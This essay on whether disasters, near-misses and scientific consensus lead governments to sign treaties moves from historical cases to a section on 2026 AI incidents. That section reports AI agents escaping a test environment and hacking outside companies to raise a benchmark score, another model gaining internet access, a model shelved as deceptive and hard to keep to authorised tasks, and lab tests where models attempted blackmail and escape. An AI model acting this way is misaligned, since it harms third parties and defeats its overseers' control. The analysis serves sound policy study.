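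The Biological Weapons Convention began with one government acting alone. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Britain had already proposed a treaty, and in 1972 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign the convention, which banned an entire class of weapons. But the convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

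The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only when senior scientists defected, beginning in 1989.

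Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, contrast the biological weapons convention, which has no inspections, with the chemical weapons convention. Inspectors under the chemical convention can arrive at a suspect site with 12 hours' notice, and the host country may not refuse them. The researchers think the lack of inspections undermined the biological convention. Governments later tried to add a system of checks, but the United States rejected it, partly to protect its companies' commercial secrets. AI companies would have the same worry about inspectors in their data centres.

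These four treaties show that governments can agree to limits without a disaster. The biological convention also shows that a major party can ignore an agreement for years. Nixon's announcement may have made the convention possible, but some officials in Moscow assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have been discussing limits on such weapons for more than ten years under the same convention that produced the laser ban. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced a large majority for binding rules halfway through the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 states more cautiously, as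 supporting such rules or being open to negotiating them.

The conference ended on 21 November without a decision to negotiate a treaty. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working on "an instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. All 128 parties have to agree to any decision. The United States wanted voluntary norms, according to JURIST, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

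*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the week. Early on, a clear majority backed talks on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that meant. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

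Løvold wants a treaty, but other reporting supports the outline of this account. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites reports by Politico and NPR that Ireland, Brazil and other supporters of binding rules softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Two European diplomats also said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules. Those countries may not have needed to say much because Russia was objecting so loudly.

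The requirement for consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because governments banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995. The most powerful armies could do without those lasers. By contrast, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the 2026 conference, and campaigners say armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

Supporters of an AGI agreement could write a treaty among themselves now, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. The landmine treaty did a great deal of good without the United States, Russia or China. This method would work much less well for AGI, because a few countries build nearly all the most capable models, and a treaty without them would limit only countries that build few or none.

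### Did governments only ban what they did not want?

One objection to all four successful bans is that the signatories gave up very little. Nobody had found anything in Antarctica worth fighting for. A bomb in orbit was less accurate than a missile on the ground and harder to maintain. The Soviet Union did think germ weapons were worth having, and it kept making them. If AGI does what its builders hope, it would be worth more than all of these together.

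The objection is a good one, but Nixon's decision does not fit it perfectly. American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, so the United States gained little from having germ weapons as well. But some of Nixon's advisers wanted a ban partly because they feared American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. A government with a lead in AI could reason similarly if it expected rivals and terrorists to steal or copy whatever it built.

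Governments have also limited weapons they valued highly. The Soviet Union and the United States gave up a class of missiles in 1987, and most countries renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers could survive being cheated because each kept thousands of other warheads. If Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that even a short lead in AGI would matter a great deal, a country cheated over AGI might have no comparable protection.

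An agreement does not have to cover everything that AGI could do. The laser protocol banned only one use of lasers, which armies could do without. Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons are similarly narrow, and more promises of this kind are possible. But a halt to superintelligence would probably require leaders to believe that whoever built it first could not control it, and so would gain very little. Most leaders today do not believe this, so the earlier bans are weak evidence that they would accept a halt.

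### Five conditions for a shock to produce a treaty

Comparisons of these disasters have suggested five conditions that make an agreement more likely. There should be an institution with the expertise and standing to bring governments together, and the cause of the harm should be clear. The harm should cross borders, so that several countries have a stake. The main governments' political interests should point the same way. And somebody should have a workable solution ready. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, met most of these conditions too. A rough scoring of the four disasters looks like this:

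| | Hiroshima | Chernobyl | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable institution | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Aligned politics | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ready solution | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Chernobyl is the only disaster with a "yes" in every row, and the only one that quickly led to a treaty. COVID-19 gets a "no" for its cause because the United States and China argued over whether the virus came from nature or a laboratory, which made cooperation harder.

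Conditions are currently poor for turning an AI disaster into an international agreement. If a model helped bring down a power grid, investigators would have to work out whether to blame the model's own behaviour, the company that deployed it or a hacker using it. No international body has both deep knowledge of AI and the authority to convene rival governments.

Four disasters are too few to establish the list as a law of politics, though, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. Either aligned politics or a ready solution alone would separate the disasters that led to agreement from the others as well as all five conditions do. Aligned politics is also too easy to identify in hindsight. If the Soviet Union had refused to sign in 1986, historians would probably say that Cold War politics had made agreement impossible.

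The choice of cases is also a problem. People who write about AI treaties keep returning to a few famous, well-documented episodes, and adding others can make disasters look more or less likely to produce treaties. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 and led to a convention on safety at sea within two years, but the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and led to no global treaty on industrial accidents for the better part of a decade. Cases with no disaster and no treaty should be by far the most common, since they include nearly every technology in nearly every year, but hardly anyone studies them. A fair test would compare how often treaties follow disasters with how often governments sign them in ordinary years. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much a disaster raises the chance of a treaty, and even a tenfold increase could leave a treaty less likely than not.

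Several of the classifications are also debatable. Three Mile Island was a near-miss, and someone who has lost a relative to an autonomous drone may object to the label "no disaster". The Biological Weapons Convention followed a 1968 army test in Utah that apparently killed thousands of sheep with nerve gas and turned many Americans against chemical and biological weapons.

Critics of nuclear comparisons point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, and that it is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a case can be useful without being similar, because people can learn from it to avoid a policy that failed or be reminded that governments once considered radical ones. That is a sensible reason to study history, but it does not help estimate how likely a treaty would be after an AI disaster. The cases can still rule out the absolute claims that a disaster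 is necessary and that one would be enough, since a single clear exception refutes either claim. They do not rule out the weaker and more plausible view that a disaster would help.

### Would anyone make good use of a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the world to stop building towards superintelligence, but they don't count on a disaster to bring that about. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they think that the world is not ready to use a warning even if it gets one.

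An AI accident may frighten developers without teaching them how to prevent the next one. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, usually without finding out what caused it. By contrast, when a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

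They also expect any disaster that people survive to draw attention to a danger other than superintelligence. In their view, a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so a much weaker system would have caused the disaster. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the real problem was the terrorist and that they must hurry to build a better defence against pandemics.

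Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. Some biologists alter viruses to make them more dangerous, which is called gain-of-function research, and experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on where the virus came from, but they argue that even a small chance that such research had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 the research was continuing in most of the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The subject had also become so partisan that a ban might be harder to achieve than before.

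The weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is their claim that clear warnings are unlikely. They describe AI models that have already tried, in laboratory tests, to blackmail people and escape from their servers, and they expect later attempts to be gradually more competent. If so, one might well fail in public and do visible damage before any succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people will have got used to such stories by then. In 2025 they described the response to the existing signs as a "collective shrug", and the talks that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 are only a slightly stronger response.

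Yudkowsky and Soares do see one way a minor disaster could lead to a ban. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians who already wanted to stop superintelligence could use an accident with a much simpler AI in the same way. But the United States could decide to invade Iraq by itself, whereas a treaty requires rivals to accept the same account of what happened, so the cause of the disaster would still have to be clear. If a runaway AI caused a blackout in Texas, the US government might well blame Chinese hackers.

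Chernobyl supports the advice to start preparing now, since the IAEA had already written its guidelines before the reactor exploded. But people who want a crash programme to reach superintelligence first would also have a plan. They could present the same disaster as proof that the country needs stronger AI, and they would need the consent of only one government.

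## Do near-misses lead to cooperation?

The strongest evidence that a near-miss can lead rivals to cooperate comes from October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Within ten months, they made their first two agreements to control their nuclear rivalry.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In mid-October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of Cuba and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. In return Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, as Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* recounts. While their armed forces prepared for war, the two leaders' messages to each other had taken hours to arrive.

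The hotline, a direct telegraph link between the two capitals, was meant to fix that. The idea was older than the crisis. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, both governments had included measures to improve communication between leaders in draft disarmament treaties earlier in 1962. But those drafts covered general disarmament and had little chance of success, and the Soviet Union would not separate its communication measures from the rest. In Washington, a presidential task force had recommended a hotline in 1961, Gale notes, but neither the military nor the State Department approved it.

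Six weeks after the crisis, the United States suggested that the two sides could adopt such measures one at a time. They signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward". The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes the timing as "no coincidence". That seems right, because the crisis had exposed the problem that a hotline would solve, and the solution was cheap and had already been proposed. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the link to keep Moscow from misunderstanding the movements of American warships.

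The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, had a much longer history. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) traces it to a Soviet proposal of 1955. By then people were already worried about fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air nuclear tests scatter over long distances. An American test in 1954, Castle Bravo, had caused the worst radiological disaster in the country's history, according to the Nuclear Museum. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959.

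Years of talks and public alarm led the three governments to stop full-scale tests late in 1958, and they held to this for nearly three years without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, a record.

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered in September 1961 to ban only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect without sending inspectors. The Soviet Union refused and insisted on a complete ban. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a similar ban that also covered tests under water and in space, and negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days.

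The offer had hardly changed, so something else must have. The crisis is the obvious candidate, and Kimball and Boese think both governments were eager to ease tensions after it. But both had also just run large series of tests, so they had less to lose by stopping than they would have had in 1961. Khrushchev was falling out with China and had reasons to want better relations with the West. People were also still angry about fallout. The arms-control scholars Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, regard the treaty as "a direct response" to concern about the environmental damage from testing.

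The terms of the treaty suggest that Williams and Viotti are at least half right. It banned the tests that spread fallout but allowed underground tests, so both sides could keep developing weapons. It would not have stopped a government from putting missiles in Cuba. The governments probably chose which tests to ban because of fallout, and the crisis helps explain why they agreed to the ban in 1963 and not two years earlier or later.

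Testing continued underground for three more decades. To win over the American military chiefs, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese write that the treaty unexpectedly reduced the pressure on governments to go further, because it removed the part of the arms race that people could see and most disliked. Negotiators did not complete a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and it has not entered into force.

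The crisis also gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more weapons. They had backed down while the United States had far more missiles than they did. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov warned an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again, and the Soviet arsenal grew rapidly over the next decade. So the same near-miss led to a hotline, helped produce a partial treaty and probably sped up the arms race.

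The Cuban Missile Crisis was unusually good at producing agreements partly because the two leaders went through it together. Two alarmed governments may still race if neither knows the other is alarmed. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had written to each other during the crisis about the danger of nuclear war, so each had good reason to think the other took it seriously.

### Able Archer 83

A later scare lacked this feature. In November 1983 NATO, the Western military alliance, rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to install missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of a surprise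 attack. During the exercise Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. The exercise ended without conflict, and the public knew nothing about the scare.

People still disagree about how close this came to war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had been seriously afraid. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not think a war was imminent. In 1990 a presidential advisory board criticised that estimate in a report that stayed secret until 2015. The board thought the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has since searched the records of the Soviet bloc and found little sign that its leaders feared an attack. The alert was real, but a cautious general could have ordered it without expecting a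 war.

The scare could have changed President Ronald Reagan even if he was wrong about Soviet fears. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody was planning to attack them. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan's change of course began around then, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and that the war scare was one of its causes.

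Able Archer cannot have been the only reason Reagan sought better relations with the Soviet Union. He had begun talking privately to the Soviet ambassador in February 1983. In October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and found it deeply depressing. Much of the detailed intelligence about the Soviet reaction to Able Archer seems to have reached the White House only after his January 1984 speech.

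Near-misses can get too much credit for the agreements that follow them. According to FAS, Reagan proposed adding fax machines to the hotline in May 1983, and talks about it opened that August, three months before Able Archer. The two governments agreed to the change in July 1984, eight months after the exercise, and that timing could make it look like a repeat of 1963.

If Able Archer influenced Reagan, it worked differently from the Cuban crisis. Reagan already thought nuclear war would be terrible. The new idea was that Soviet leaders might sincerely fear the United States. Jervis described how governments tend to assume that everyone can see they mean no harm. A near-miss can correct that mistake, but only if the government finds out how its rival reacted, which in this case required a spy.

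### Why a narrow escape can reassure people

In experiments, people often take a near-miss as a sign of safety, which Kennedy and Khrushchev did not do after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure, or a near-miss in which only chance prevented failure. Both groups rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed differently.

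Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near-misses influence people's own choices. In one experiment, they gave everyone the same data on how often equipment failed, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near-misses. In these studies, people with near-miss information more often picked the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. They reached this conclusion after considering whether people had revised the odds, since equipment that keeps surviving may be sturdier than the data suggest.

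*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) compared people who had been through a near-miss with people who had not. Those who had escaped flood damage by chance chose less insurance, and some chose none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. The participants included professional risk analysts, who behaved the same way as everyone else.

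How people interpret a near-miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took fewer precautions, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for households deciding whether to flee a hurricane, for Caribbean cruises during hurricane season and for deep-water oil drilling. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the reassuring kind of near-miss "resilient" and the worrying kind "vulnerable", and thinks the difference comes from how dangerous the remembered event feels. For example, remembering a storm that did no damage is more comforting than remembering one that did visible harm nearby.

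The comparison with people who have never heard of a near-miss makes this less encouraging. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told one group about a past near-miss with no bad consequences, a second group about one with obvious harm, and a third group nothing. The first group took fewer precautions than either of the others. They had become more optimistic, though their general appetite for risk was the same. In this line of research, people who hear about a worrying near-miss are only about as careful as people who have heard nothing, so the worrying version mostly just cancels out the false comfort. For near-misses to lead to a treaty, they would have to make people more careful than if they had heard nothing.

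These results may not apply directly to governments, partly because most of the participants were making choices in imaginary situations. When the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied real evacuations in 1996, they found little sign of the effect. Many people in South Carolina had left home ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted journey played only a minor part in their decisions. People on that coast also know what a hurricane is, whereas a minister who has never thought about AI escaping from a laboratory may learn from the first incident that this is possible.

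It can even be rational to find a near-miss reassuring. Suppose an official estimates the number of AI disasters to expect each year by multiplying the number of times models escape from control by the share of escapes that end in disaster. The official has no idea what that share is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 1/2. After n harmless escapes, the estimate falls to

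1/(n + 2),

or 1/5 after three. If the official had expected one escape every ten years and now expects one every year, the expected number of disasters rises from 0.05 to 0.2 a year. If the official had expected one escape a year and now expects two, it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Three harmless incidents should therefore alarm someone who thought they hardly ever happened, and slightly reassure someone who was already expecting them.

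This calculation assumes that the next escape will be about as dangerous as the last. That is reasonable for hurricanes but not for AI, because next year's models will be able to do more. An escape that did little harm is evidence about the model that escaped, and the official should give it much less weight when judging a model that is better at hacking and avoiding detection.

### The AI incidents of 2026

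Several alarming events at American AI companies in 2026 give evidence of how governments respond to near-misses, though not all of them were near-misses in the strict sense. The reactions differed a good deal.

| Event | At the company | In the US government | Between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reveals that Claude Mythos can find and exploit hidden software flaws (7 April) | Keeps the model unreleased at the time | Starts to act as a gatekeeper for new models | No agreement clearly linked to it |
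| OpenAI reveals that its agents broke into outside companies (21 July) | Pauses some training | Hears OpenAI's case for slowing down, but rejects a pause | US-China incident channel two months later, link uncertain |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access (September) | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, then tightens containment | Nothing clearly linked to it | Nothing clearly linked to it |
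| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests (reported 28 September) | Drops the planned October release | Nothing clearly linked to it | Nothing clearly linked to it |

The Mythos disclosure led to the strongest response from Washington, although nothing had gone wrong. The model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios credits the news with prompting the Trump administration to take on a new role as gatekeeper. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The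 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers both the order and the export controls.

Axios is probably right about the cause, since the administration had largely resisted binding rules until then. But a government trying to win a race would also take control of a powerful technology, and Washington may have seen Mythos as a weapon as much as a danger.

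The July incident was closer to a near-miss. OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They were trying to raise their score on a test of cybersecurity skills. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026).

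Altman's word is close to what Dillon and Tinsley mean by felt risk. He had known for years that AI might be dangerous, and this incident made the danger feel real. So there is good evidence that the incident caused the pause at OpenAI. But the pause was short and partial, and within two months of the disclosure OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a large step towards AGI. The company still had no formal policy at that point for reporting serious incidents to the public, as its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, admitted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

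The effect on the US government was much weaker. Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking for an international way to do it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A near-miss will not lead someone who believes this to change course, because more evidence of danger does not make holding back a better response to a rival that is certain to race. An incident could change Bessent's conclusion only if it also alarmed Beijing and he knew that it had.

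September's incident led to the clearest correction. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures address the failure directly, but a model had already escaped containment in July, and the company's first round of fixes did not prevent the September breach.

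OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, although the model had not escaped. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, or whether an AI does what its developers intend. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The summer's incidents may have made OpenAI stricter, but it might have rejected the model anyway. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed the company but did not stop it from competing.

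The only plausible case so far of a near-miss leading governments to cooperate on AI is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to in September. It resembles the hotline and came two months after OpenAI's disclosure, but the two countries had already held talks on AI in 2024, and Xi's visit to Washington gave both a reason to have something to announce. The July breach may have helped, but the timing would be the same if it had made no difference. The hotline's history weakens the complaint that nobody knows which incidents would justify using the channel. In 1962 the United States argued that listing in advance every situation in which leaders might use the hotline was neither necessary nor desirable.

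The further people were from the company, the less these incidents changed what they did. The experiments suggest one reason. An official in Washington could see an incident as a disaster that almost happened or as proof that the company can handle its own problems, and a good response makes the second reading more convincing. OpenAI responded well: it told the public what had happened, stopped some of its work and came back with better barriers. This is awkward, since nobody wants companies to respond badly so that governments will take the danger more seriously.

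Another reason is that these were American incidents. Chinese officials could see the July breach as one careless American company's problem, just as the United States treated Three Mile Island as a fault it could fix at home. In 1962, the same event endangered both leaders. The closest equivalent for AI would be an incident that threatened both countries at once and that neither could blame on the other.

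### Do repeated near-misses build pressure?

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that near-misses can have a cumulative effect. In August it paused some reinforcement learning. In September it stopped training and evaluating all of its most capable models, then resumed under stricter rules. Axios wrote that momentum for a slowdown had reached a "historic tipping point", although the White House had not yet shown any willingness to support one.

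Near-misses can also make people complacent. On many flights of the American space shuttle, pieces of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and did only minor damage, and NASA came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam punched a hole in the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Tinsley argues that most man-made disasters follow near-misses like these, and that organisations often fail to learn from them. Part of this pattern is hindsight, because investigators search for warnings after an accident and nobody lists the warnings that no accident followed, but NASA had been recording the foam loss for years before *Columbia* was destroyed.

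Gradual change is especially easy to get used to. The cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people took climate change more seriously when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a graph of slowly rising temperatures. Reports on AI incidents could similarly state each year whether a model got out of its test environment. A change from no to yes is harder to miss than a gain of a few points on a benchmark.

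That would work only if companies reported what happened. Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Near-misses were less likely to be reported when the agency's attention to safety was low, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Reporting improved when NASA put safety ahead of other goals and stressed how much a project mattered. A fall in reported AI incidents could therefore mean that the models had become safer or that the companies had become more careless, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

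A weak response to the first few near-misses does not prove that people have got used to them, because a government that is slowly becoming alarmed looks the same as one that has stopped paying attention until its estimate of the risk crosses a threshold. In the two-player model, that threshold is 1/6. An incident that raised leaders' estimate from 10 to 15 per cent would have no visible effect, but a similar one that raised it to 20 per cent could lead them to cooperate, provided each side also trusted the other enough.

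The events of 2026 are too few and too recent to show whether near-misses are adding to the pressure to cooperate or people are getting used to them. Pressure would seem to be growing if the next escape led Washington or Beijing to do something it had refused to do after July. Another short pause at one company and a few days of headlines would instead support those who expect people to get used to such events.

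## Can scientific agreement bring governments together?

Scientists can describe a danger before it has hurt anyone, and rival governments sometimes believe them. Officials in Beijing might dismiss an incident at OpenAI, but would find it harder to dismiss a result that Chinese researchers had checked themselves.

### How experts influence governments

Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a journal issue on expert influence, gave the standard account of epistemic communities. Members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a preferred policy, so two chemists who disagree about the cause probably can't belong to the same community. Members need not share a profession, so a community can include both a chemist and an economist.

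The process starts when a state is unsure of its own interests. Haas points out that this often happens on technical questions, though many theories of international relations assume that states know what their interests are. A minister who hears that a gas may be damaging an invisible layer of the atmosphere has no political instinct to rely on, and asks specialists. They explain what is likely to happen, and the minister uses this to work out what the country should want. Some of the specialists take jobs in ministries and international bodies, so their influence can outlast the original alarm. If specialists in several capitals hold the same view, their governments may come to want compatible things without anyone making a concession.

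Haas thinks it often takes a crisis to make leaders ask experts for help, which makes it less likely that science can take the place of a disaster. But a scientific report can itself be the shock if it gets into the news and alarms voters and ministers at the same time.

Leaders may also listen only to advice that suits them. Some of the researchers Haas draws on assume that leaders defer to credible experts, while others assume that leaders use experts to get what they already wanted. When experts are divided, politics tends to decide the matter. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped design the post-war economic order. He found that their agreement mattered only in areas away from the main political fights, but AI is now in the middle of several.

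### Pugwash and missile defence

Nuclear strategy was also a political fight, yet experts seem to have changed what both superpowers wanted. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces nuclear arms control to a group of American scientists and strategists. Since no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, these experts had to rely on theories and models, much as people who study superintelligence do today. The group consisted of several factions with some common ground against their opponents. The US government adopted their ideas as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union.

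The hardest of these ideas to accept was that defending a country against missiles could be dangerous. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots down incoming warheads, and by the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a system of them around Moscow. American scientists objected that such defences would speed up the arms race, because a rival could overwhelm them by building more warheads, which was cheaper than building defences. They also argued that both sides would be tempted to strike first in a crisis, because defences that could never stop a full attack might stop the weaker retaliation of a country that had already lost most of its missiles.

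They put this case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both blocs first met in 1957. At the time, the two sides had almost no other way to talk about security. The conferences were too large for detailed work, and *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) gives much of the credit to a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of them. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) reports that American scientists proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems during conversations in 1964, and that two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government.

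In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences and allowed each other two defended sites, which they cut to one in 1974. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Kubbig believes the Americans radically changed the Soviet leadership's position. Rani, who examined the evidence claim by claim in a case study of Pugwash, is more cautious. There is strong evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal meetings. The evidence that the scientists then changed their government's mind is much weaker, because although they had access to the top leaders, hardly any record survives of what they said. The government was also slow to accept the argument. In June 1967 the Soviet premier,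 Alexei Kosygin, was still telling the Americans that defence was moral and attack was not.

The Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the treaty. They wanted an arms agreement with the United States, and they may have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up very little. If they still had hopes for it, the scientists' warning was probably crucial. Rani thinks the two possibilities are about equally likely, and suspects that the treaty did little to slow the arms race as a whole.

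Pugwash's success is therefore plausible but unproven. The process was also slow, as the treaty came 15 years after the first conference and eight years after the 1964 talks. AI researchers who want to repeat it may have much less time.

### The ozone layer

Scientists had a clearer influence on the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and they had it before they could prove their case.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. Sunlight breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would mean more skin cancer. The loss was still a prediction, and nobody had yet measured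 it.

The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers resisted further limits, and for a while new research seemed to support them. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, but by 1984 it had lowered its forecast to between 2 and 4 per cent. In March 1985 about twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs.

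Two months later, three British scientists, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in the southern spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some researchers blamed chlorine, while others suspected unusual winds or the solar cycle.

Governments agreed to limit CFCs before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that the talks had left the hole aside because nobody could explain it. Measurements from research aircraft that flew into the hole that September showed that ozone fell where a chlorine compound rose. The researchers announced this about two weeks after the signing. A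 scientific panel confirmed the role of CFCs in March 1988, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

The hole very likely influenced the negotiators, who could read about it in the newspapers. But they acted without a settled explanation of it, relying on a theory that was 13 years old.

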